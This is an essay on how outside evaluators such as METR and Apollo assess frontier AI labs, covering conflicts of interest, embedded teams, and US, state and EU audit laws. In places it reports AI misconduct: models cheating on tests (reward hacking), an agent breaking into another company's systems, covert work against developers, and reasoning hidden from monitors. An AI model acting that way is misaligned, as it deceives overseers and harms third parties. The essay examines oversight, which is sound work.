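Other critics have the opposite complaint, that people who fear AI are too patient with the companies building it. In a debate that Albergotti cites, the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees are sincerely concerned, but said that this made the company's mission hypocritical. He argued that by building AI anyway, the company "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". An evaluator's presence could have the same effect, because a lab that can say METR is inside the building looks responsible even if METR has not yet reported anything.

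OpenAI gave these critics an example on 16 November, when METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire agreed to carry out first assessments there. thezvi reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, and he writes that the conditions fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. But he approves of the four evaluators and thinks people should be glad that OpenAI is allowing the work voluntarily.

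Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a strong reason to accept poor terms from a lab, because some information about the danger seems far better than none. They also have a strong reason to refuse, because a weak assessment could reassure the public when it ought to be worried. Each evaluator that accepts poor terms makes it easier for a lab to offer the same terms to the next one. Evaluators who all know each other could agree on minimum terms and hold to them, so a close professional circle might help protect independence in this way.

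### What the remedies would cost

A ban on shareholdings is the remedy with the fewest drawbacks. It removes a clear conflict of interest, and the field loses hardly any expertise, since people can sell their shares and keep what they know. Former lab employees may be unable to sell shares in a private company quickly, but they could stay off that lab's assessments until they do. Anthropic's planned stock market listing should eventually make its shares easier to sell, though it would also put the company into many ordinary index funds. An exception for broad funds, like the one Transformer makes, would solve that problem.

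Recusal is more burdensome because it reduces the number of available assessors, and the size of the reduction depends heavily on how widely the rule applies. Suppose ten people can assess research acceleration, and each has a 30% chance of having a disqualifying tie to any given lab. A rule that barred people only from assessing labs they have ties to would leave an average of seven available for each assessment. A rule that excluded anyone with a tie to any of four labs would leave two or three, if ties to different labs were unrelated. Evaluators could therefore be strict about close ties to the lab under assessment, but they would have too few people if they required assessors to have no ties to the industry.

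A recused expert can still be useful. Someone who left Anthropic last year could explain to the assessors how its training works, as long as other people wrote the conclusions and readers knew about the arrangement.

Cooling-off periods have practical and legal problems. A rule that people must wait two years before assessing a former employer would weaken old loyalties, but their knowledge would become outdated just as quickly. Stopping evaluators from joining a lab afterwards would be legally difficult for METR because it is based in California, where courts generally won't enforce contracts that stop people from taking another job.

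US law avoids this problem for accountants by restricting the firm. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit at the firm within the previous year. Companies have many accounting firms to choose from, but a lab subject to the same rule could get rid of an unusually strict evaluator by hiring one of its staff. A rule for AI would have to put the burden on the lab, perhaps by requiring it to give another team the same access. It would also help to have someone else re-check the recent conclusions of anyone who leaves for the lab, since the credit rating evidence suggests that work from the last few months before a move is the most suspect.

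None of these measures addresses shared beliefs. The natural remedy for those is to include people who disagree. Suppose each reviewer's estimate of a risk has a typical error of 1, and the errors of any two reviewers from the same circle have a correlation of 0.5 because they rely on some of the same assumptions. Averaging two of their estimates reduces the typical error to 0.87. Averaging more can never reduce it below 0.71, because the shared part of the error doesn't average out. Averaging the estimates of just two reviewers whose errors are unrelated also reduces it to 0.71.

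That assumes the outsider is equally good at the job. If the outsider's typical error were 1.5, a simple average of one insider and one outsider would have a typical error of 0.90, slightly worse than the average of two insiders. Few people can assess a frontier lab, so this is a serious objection to choosing reviewers for their opinions. An outsider may be more useful as a critic than as a second estimator. METR could give its draft to somebody who thinks the danger is exaggerated and to somebody who thinks METR is too soft on the labs, then publish their objections beside its own conclusions. The lab would have to let both read the confidential evidence, or they could criticise only the public part.

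Separating advice from assessment would deal with much of the self-review problem. METR could have one group advise labs on their policies and another assess those policies, although it is too small to split into many groups. Assessors should still be able to comment on drafts, because their comments lead labs to correct real errors. Reviewing both the original report and the revised one, as METR did in 2026, is a reasonable compromise. The larger question is whether responsible scaling policies restrain labs at all, and it would be better to ask someone who had no part in creating them. That person need not be an expert on frontier models, because most of the evidence is what the labs promised, what they later changed and what they did when they neared a threshold.

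## Evaluators who work inside the lab

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working inside the company. Staff ties matter more here than in METR's earlier work, because the six work each day alongside the people whose decisions they assess.

CNA reported that the evaluators working inside Anthropic have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what the company's own risk assessment teams have. According to Clubic, Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between what it knows about its models and what its evaluators know, and thinks their access should extend to training and safeguards.

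The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Withholding customer data protects users' privacy, but it probably means the team has to rely on Anthropic's account of how models behave when customers use them. Withholding architecture is more awkward, because a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, which would matter a great deal for monitoring. Anthropic generally tries to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it, but to get them, the team may have to argue that a risk depends on a design it hasn't seen.

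Binding agreements also separate the six from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work, Clubic reports. Labs have some reason to ask for this, since METR works with several competing labs and, according to its list of updates, attackers stole one of its access keys earlier in 2026. The key was only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

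METR told Reuters that the team's report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work". As of 23 November, METR's list of updates, which isn't complete, included no report from the team. METR's known publications about Anthropic since the announcement came from separate work, so outsiders can't yet judge the arrangement by its results.

### What evaluators can learn at a lab

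METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks before the announcement, shows what evaluators can do from outside the lab. METR (2026) tested the model's capabilities on five tasks over ten business days through an API (a remote connection for sending inputs to a model and receiving its outputs). Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Giving the model difficult tasks helps to answer the first question. The second is about the company, so nobody could answer it from the model's test scores alone. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment.

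An evaluator with access to training can investigate where a behaviour came from. If a finished model cheats on tests, it may have learned to do so from one badly designed exercise or from hundreds. An evaluator could test copies saved at different stages of training to find out when the cheating began and what the model was learning at the time. The lab could then fix the cause instead of training the model to hide the cheating.

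Evaluators inside a lab can also hear disagreements, such as those over the answers to Anthropic's staff survey, before the company settles on a public position. They may also learn about near misses. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim can tell the public, but if the lab stops the agent in time, people outside might never know. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but an evaluator inside the lab with access to incident records could check a claim like it without waiting for a court case.

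### How closeness can affect judgement

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague. This should help the evaluators learn more, but it could also make them think like colleagues. Suppose an evaluator finds a gap in the lab's monitoring. After six months in the office, they know who built the system, how short of time that person was and when a fix is due. Some of this knowledge helps them judge the risk accurately, since a gap that staff will close on Friday is less dangerous than one nobody is working on. But it also makes a forgiving report easier to write, and the evaluator may not notice whether they are being more accurate or just more lenient.

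The separation between the team and the rest of METR protects Anthropic's secrets, but it could make this worse. Colleagues who can't see the evidence can't challenge how the team interprets it, so METR loses some of the criticism that would help protect its judgement. Outside the team, the people best placed to discuss a puzzling result with its six members are therefore Anthropic staff.

An evaluator with access like an employee's can also end up with an employee's blind spots. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents missed the fourth break-in, and an embedded evaluator who relied on that search would have missed it too. Embedded evaluators can look further, but they need to learn how the lab's records and search tools work to know what these leave out, and the people who can explain them work for the lab.

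### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to receive far more material than it can read and to spend most of its time keeping up, even before it designs any tests of its own. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems wherever they have time to look, but nobody knows what they would have found elsewhere.

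Six people could complete about ten studies a year the size of METR's earlier study of research acceleration, if they did nothing else. That study took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks, and six people who each work 46 weeks a year have 276 person-weeks.

The six evaluators could not read every transcript. Anthropic's wider search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. If each evaluator read one a minute for eight hours each working day, the six would read 2,880 a day and finish in about 670 years. The original search covered only 141,000, which would take them 49 working days, though many agent transcripts are far too long to read in a minute.

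AI can help evaluators read more, but it isn't always reliable. After the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that reports from the team's AI agents were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

Random sampling wouldn't solve the problem either, because the worst events are rare. If three of those 141,000 transcripts showed a break-in and the team read 3,000 at random, it would have about a 6% chance of seeing at least one. So the team has to search for particular warning signs, and it will tend to find the kinds of trouble it already has in mind.

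But Krell's objection applies much more to declaring a lab safe than to finding faults in it. In March 2026, METR published the results of a test in which one employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Six people could do a lot of useful work of this kind, and any fault they find is real even if they left much unexamined. If they report finding nothing, readers need to know exactly where they looked.

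Krell would judge the arrangement by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. METR might not have enough people for that. Its website lists about 25 technical staff, and placing six at each of four labs would take 24 of them.

### Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic defends the arrangement by comparing the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, as Amodei had in September. According to Clubic, Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. Krell thinks it weakens Anthropic's defense, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

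Large teams miss things too. In 2012, traders in JPMorgan's chief investment office lost about $6 billion. In May of that year, the New York Times reported that roughly 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff from another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, worked inside the bank. None of them worked in the chief investment office. More people would presumably have helped only if the regulators had assigned some of them to that office.

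The best-known evidence that resident examiners can become too deferential comes from the New York Fed. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what its supervisors had done wrong. *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) describes supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and so pursued problems less forcefully. One person Beim interviewed said they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks on the job.

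Beim also found that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that the search for consensus weakened their findings. These supervisors had legal powers and a public employer, so neither is enough to keep an examiner independent. But the interviews can't show how much of the problem came from working close to bankers, because Beim had no comparison group of supervisors who worked at a distance. An institution with these habits might have produced weak findings wherever its supervisors worked.

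METR seems less timid about letting its staff disagree in public. Ajeya Cotra publicly went further than her colleagues over Anthropic's threshold, which an organisation that forced its staff into a consensus would probably not have allowed.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares how federal and state examiners judged the same American banks. The two kinds of examiner take turns at many banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. They apply the same rules and grade banks on the same scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The comparison is sound because the timetable decides who examines a bank next.

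Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly offset these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Under federal examiners, banks also reported worse assets and held more capital against losses. The state examiners' leniency seems to have done harm, because where they were more lenient relative to federal examiners, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid.

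State examiners were softer, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the difference was related to how much weight examiners gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their resources. They found no support for explanations based on self-interest, including the hope of a job in banking. These findings don't show that state examiners were softer because they knew the bankers better. The study also can't show what happens when an examiner stays, because both groups it compared came and went.

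Its lesson for METR is that an evaluator's other concerns can compete with accuracy. A state examiner may hesitate to downgrade a bank if the town needs its loans. Even an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic might hesitate to publish something that would help a less careful rival, if they thought Anthropic was the most careful of the leading labs.

### When Boeing's employees acted for the regulator

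The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some employees of manufacturers approve designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees dealt directly with the FAA until 2009, when the company adopted a system in which "authorized representatives" reported to Boeing managers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by investigators for a US House committee, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA.

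The committee also obtained a survey that Boeing conducted among its representatives in 2016. 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

This is strong evidence against letting a lab's own employees act as its outside evaluators. It is weaker evidence against METR's team, whose members don't depend on Anthropic for their salaries or promotions. Some of the FAA's failures also came from being too far from Boeing's designers. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the FAA's engineers did not fully understand the system. *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 people, while Boeing had about 1,500 working under the delegation. An official who worked beside the designers might have noticed the change to MCAS.

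| | Resident bank examiners | Boeing's authorized representatives | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | A regulator | Boeing | METR |
| Basis for access | Law | Their jobs at Boeing | An agreement with Anthropic |
| Formal power | The regulator can order changes | Could approve or reject designs for the FAA | None |
| Findings | Confidential | Went to Boeing and the FAA | METR can publish, subject to limited redactions |

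The legal difference matters most when relations are bad. A bank that withholds records from its examiners breaks the law, and the regulator can punish it or restrict its business. If Anthropic withheld a document, METR could complain in public or leave. METR can tell the public what it finds, which bank examiners normally can't, but publicity is its only sanction and works only if somebody else is willing to act.

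### Rotation, a second team and someone to report to

Bank regulators move their lead examiners to another bank every few years, and US law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the regulator before joining a bank they examined. METR could rotate its embedded staff too, but newcomers would need time to learn how Anthropic works. If that takes three months, they would spend a quarter of a one-year placement learning, or an eighth of a two-year placement. METR could replace two of the six every eight months, which would limit each person to two years and always keep four who know the lab. Rotation would weaken friendships with lab staff, but it would do little about assumptions that the whole team shares and passes on to newcomers.

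A second evaluator could question those assumptions. The alternating bank examinations would be hard to copy, because Agarwal and colleagues could measure leniency only by comparing verdicts across thousands of banks. There are only a few frontier labs, and their models change every few months. If a second team arrived a year after METR and wrote a harsher report, the reason might be that the new models were worse. Two teams would have to examine the same models at the same time, at least on a few important questions, and reach their conclusions before comparing them.

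METR's staff already report to an employer outside the lab, unlike Boeing's representatives. After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA approval over individual representatives and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfered with them. METR's remaining weakness is the information barrier between the six staff working inside Anthropic and the rest of METR. METR could let one senior person who works outside Anthropic read everything the six read and challenge their conclusions before publication. That person should have no part in negotiating METR's access to Anthropic, because protecting that access would give them a reason to soften the report.

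The team also needs a way to report urgent findings quickly. A public report might take weeks to write and clear for release, and a lab could start using a dangerous model internally before then. An agreed route to Anthropic's board would be faster, and would help most if the directors had to reply in writing, so that METR could later publish whether they had acted.

### OpenAI's version

The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November are narrower than the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. They cover four separate projects, whose details come from thezvi.

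| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Samples of saved models, training transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a further eight intended in early 2027 |
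| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Some of these projects could produce better evidence than a broader assignment. Apollo's team has about 104 person-weeks to assess four claims, or 26 per claim, which is close to what METR spent on research acceleration at Anthropic. METR can also set its own priorities within the training run. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't settled the scope.

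But the assessors can't investigate freely. They have no access to Slack, where much of a company's daily argument takes place, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual team members. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. None of the four projects includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

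Thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks like a contractor's, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire is still not an evaluator, because it was hired to help OpenAI, though turning down that much money suggests some independence of mind.

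ITPro reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, with further "embedded engagements" to come, and says they support its commitments under a White House accord on independent assessment. thezvi hopes the agreements will lead to the access Altman promised. During his last week at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers it dismissed, watched outside assessors bargain for small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why the assessors had to negotiate for something Altman had already promised, and wrote that nobody had a good answer.

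## Laws and standards that would give evaluators authority

An evaluator given all the access it asked for would still have no way to make a lab act on a finding. When METR reported in November that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold, Anthropic voluntarily promised an analysis, but nothing obliged it to reply, agree or delay a model.

The consequences of an unfavourable report currently depend on what other people decide to do. Newspapers may cover it, which might be enough to make the lab fix something easy, such as a badly designed survey. The lab may apply its own safety policy, but it decides whether it has reached one of the policy's thresholds and can rewrite the policy. Customers may go elsewhere, though they can't boycott a model that the lab uses only internally. Regulators may treat the report as a lead. California's attorney general, for example, doesn't have to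 read METR's reports, but can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, under SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026.

### What the labs have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and is responsible for getting problems fixed.

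*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. A bad report goes to the company's own directors.

The White House and the signatories have since set some dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and "will aim to" have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so they may be able to meet the first date under existing agreements. A company without an evaluator has four weeks to hire one of the few organisations that can do the job.

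Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would probably gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. Her question is still a good one, because a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor that nobody else has vetted.

An industry body might do the vetting. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such organisations can have the power to enforce their rules. The one that supervises American stockbrokers can expel them, and a government commission supervises it. Without similar government supervision, the labs would be writing the criteria for their own audits.

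The accord could still acquire some legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that didn't sign. If a model caused serious harm and the victims sued, a lab that had ignored its auditor's warning would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. A lawsuit would help only after the harm, but the prospect of one might make directors read the auditor's reports more carefully.

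AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. An evaluator can cite the standard when refusing bad terms, so that the refusal doesn't seem like a personal demand. But the lab is free to look for another evaluator, which may accept those terms. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard can't stop a lab from using future access as leverage. This objection would apply to any voluntary standard.

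### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and have an outside auditor check its compliance every year. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally.

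Under the Illinois Act, the lab chooses and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define that phrase, so a court could read it as covering only shares, or as also covering a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic. Under either reading, Illinois still lets a lab hire whichever competent auditor it expects to be most lenient, a choice that the Gujarat experiment removed.

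The rules on access are much stronger. The auditor has a right to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever the lab publishes under the Act. METR has had such material only when labs agreed to provide it. The lab may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions against theft are sensible, but an auditor without notes would struggle to do an analysis as complicated as METR's estimate of research acceleration.

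The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets, among other things, and that exemption would probably cover much of what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. The lab must describe each redaction and justify it as far as secrecy permits. The Act doesn't give the auditor a right to object in public, although METR's embedded team can do so.

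State officials may see no more than the public does. The Act gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to the audit report "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, so the legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit. But officials would have to decide whether to sue before seeing the evidence.

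The Act's ban on retaliation also doesn't cover employees who talk only to outside auditors. It protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Other laws may protect employees who talk to auditors, but this section would give little help to someone in the position of Tomek Korbak, METR's former contact at OpenAI, unless he had also gone to one of the listed recipients.

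### Licensed auditors in California

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two laws that California enacted in September 2026. Under SB 813, an organisation can apply to a state agency to be designated an independent verification organisation (IVO) if it shows expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

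California's SB 813 doesn't require developers to have an evaluation, and a lab that wants one can still choose the evaluator and negotiate the terms. Illinois requires audits but doesn't license auditors. A lab could satisfy the Illinois law by hiring an organisation that California had designated. That would be better than either law alone, but the lab would still choose its auditor.

In May 2026, Connecticut created a pilot in which up to five approved independent verification organizations (IVOs) can assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Companies that pass get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, meaning they can use the result to help defend themselves in court. This incentive might attract more companies than a purely voluntary scheme, but it also gives them a reason to look for a lenient IVO.

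### The bills in Congress

A federal law could override much of this. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require audits twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If Congress passed such a freeze in 2027, the first Illinois audits might not happen until 2030.

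DLA Piper (2026) explains that under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee the auditors, but labs would hire them. Licensing would stop a lab from hiring an unqualified auditor, but the lab could still choose the most lenient licensed one.

Kalkar and colleagues note that the draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. An auditor could then publish a harsh report without worrying that the lab would sue. But people harmed by a model couldn't sue an auditor that had carelessly approved it, so auditors would have less reason to be thorough.

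*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft. Obernolte and Scott Franklin, another Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Kalkar and colleagues report that organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess the largest developers every six months. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists the bill's other tools as model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and continuing assessments, none of which is a power to halt a model.

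An audit every six months is better than one every year, but it is still slow. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that a leading lab releases a model about every two months on average, so an annual audit would cover about six models and a half-yearly one about three. Some of those models would be obsolete before anyone outside the lab could read the audit's findings.

The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats then take control of both chambers. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects them to press for laws on frontier safety, but considers the timing and scope uncertain while a Republican is president.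 Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may move faster.

A lab can comply with Illinois's Act by following federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent, including on third-party audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The White House accord presumably wouldn't qualify, because it has no requirements, and the federal rules must be in a law, regulation or guidance document that requires audits.

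### Europe, and governments that do their own testing

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but labs that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Under the code, a lab with a model that could pose systemic risks must bring in qualified outside evaluators, whom it chooses itself. It doesn't need them if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The code asks for appropriate access but doesn't define it, so an evaluator may have to negotiate for access much as METR does.

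Labs must document external evaluations in their reports to the regulator, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The public gets only high-level summaries.

The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it demand access and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed a draft of the detailed rules in April. The draft would let the Commission access a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure that runs it, and would give it every level of access that the company gives its own staff. That is more access than METR's team has at Anthropic, and the lab couldn't withdraw it. If the Commission appointed an organisation like METR as its expert, the evaluator would have a mandate and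 guaranteed access without becoming a government department.

Elsewhere, government testing tends to depend on the labs' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements with the labs. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a federal process for reviewing frontier models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. But the framework behind it is voluntary, and it was secret as of 9 September, when ARI (2026), an AI policy group, published a coalition letter about it. Outsiders couldn't tell what a lab agreed to by taking part, or what officials would do if a test went badly.

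These institutes also need political support. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, says it has refocused on the science of evaluation. Better measurement is useful, and none of this shows that anyone softened a finding. But ministers can change an institute's purpose, so it may be as reluctant to offend them as a private evaluator is to offend a lab.

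### One bad finding under six arrangements

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a lab has been using a powerful new model internally for two months without the safeguards it promised in its published policy.

| Arrangement | Who would learn of it | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Anthropic, then the public when METR publishes | Criticism; Anthropic decides what to do |
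| White House accord | The lab's board committee | The committee is supposed to get it fixed |
| Illinois SB 315 | The lab, then the public and state officials in redacted form | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| California SB 813 | The lab, if it had asked for an evaluation | The law obliges the lab to do nothing |
| EU code and AI Act | The Commission, through the lab's report | The Commission can demand fixes, take the model off the EU market and impose fines |
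| Anthropic's draft federal bill | The Department of Commerce, if the evaluator finds an imminent danger | The department can ask a judge to halt the model |

Even the European power to take a model off the market may do little about a model that the lab has never sold.

The size of the fines also matters. Say the lab has annual revenue of $20 billion, and waiting for the safeguards would have cost it $100 million in profit. Even a guaranteed fine of $1 million wouldn't deter it. The AI Act allows fines on these developers of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for this lab. If breaking the policy also breached the Act, the lab would do better to wait if it saw more than a one in six chance of the full fine. Illinois's penalty would matter mainly because a lawsuit would be embarrassing.

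Anthropic's bill is the only proposal in the table that would let an American official seek to stop a model, though no agency could suspend one on its own authority. Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, relaying Reuters, reports that the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger, serious enough to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Labs could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing its work to tell the department.

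Having to convince a judge that a danger is imminent is a much higher bar than the standard of unacceptable risk that Amodei proposed in June, though it would protect labs from an official with a political grudge. The missing safeguards in the example probably wouldn't meet it, and a finding like METR's in November probably wouldn't either, since faster research raises the danger from models that don't exist yet. The bill covers emergencies, but most of what METR has reported so far is weak arguments, rising risks and doubtful thresholds. A regulator would need milder powers to deal with those, such as ordering a lab to add a safeguard or answer an objection, as bank regulators can.

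### Two designs for a complete system

*Frontier AI Auditing* comes from a large group led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. Some contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if labs had to be audited. The paper proposes that auditors examine a whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions.

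The paper's four assurance levels are useful for judging the laws. It recommends the lowest level, which it describes as the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading labs. At the second level, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper says the top two levels aren't yet feasible. So even a well-written law couldn't currently guarantee that an audit would catch a lab determined to mislead its auditors.

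An audit's conclusions would also expire when their assumptions stopped being true, as they might after the release of a new model.

The paper proposes that a nonprofit oversee the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms. The government would have final approval over the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This arrangement would answer Desai's question more convincingly than leaving the labs to vet auditors themselves.

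Kalkar and colleagues go further in separating the people who pay, choose, test and punish. An evaluation under their scheme would go roughly as follows:

1. Evaluators bid for the job with a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
2. The administrator of a compulsory industry fund picks one. The lab can object to a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but can't choose.
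3. If the lab refuses a request for information, it has to suggest an alternative. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
4. The evaluator reports what passed, what failed and what it couldn't judge. "Insufficient evidence" is a valid finding, so a lab can't earn a pass by withholding information.
5. The body that oversees evaluators receives the full report, while the public gets a standard statement of the result and its limits.
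6. If the lab disputes the findings, a second panel examines them, using reserve money that neither the lab nor the original evaluator can block.

This would deal with most of the weaknesses in METR's position. An evaluator would have no reason to fear losing its next job for being blunt, and an arbitrator could have settled some of METR's arguments over access. But according to the paper, many of the necessary institutions don't exist or have no mandate for this work. The paper also treats findings as "evidence, not verdicts", so a regulator or court would still have to act on them.

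Compulsory payment is an important part of the design. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. That gave the board some security, but it still depends on Meta to top up the trust. American drug companies have had to pay fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. The pooled fund described in Tech Policy Press would at first be closer to the Meta model, because it would rely on the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues would give companies no part in governing the fund.

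The two papers disagree about what to evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply to a particular system in a particular use, such as a tutoring program in a school, and they argue that the focus on catastrophe reflects the developers' agenda. They have a point about neglected everyday harms, but a rule like theirs would be a bad fit for METR's most important recent work, which concerns the pace of research across a whole company, Anthropic. The company-wide audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* suit such questions much better.

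### What compulsory audits could make worse

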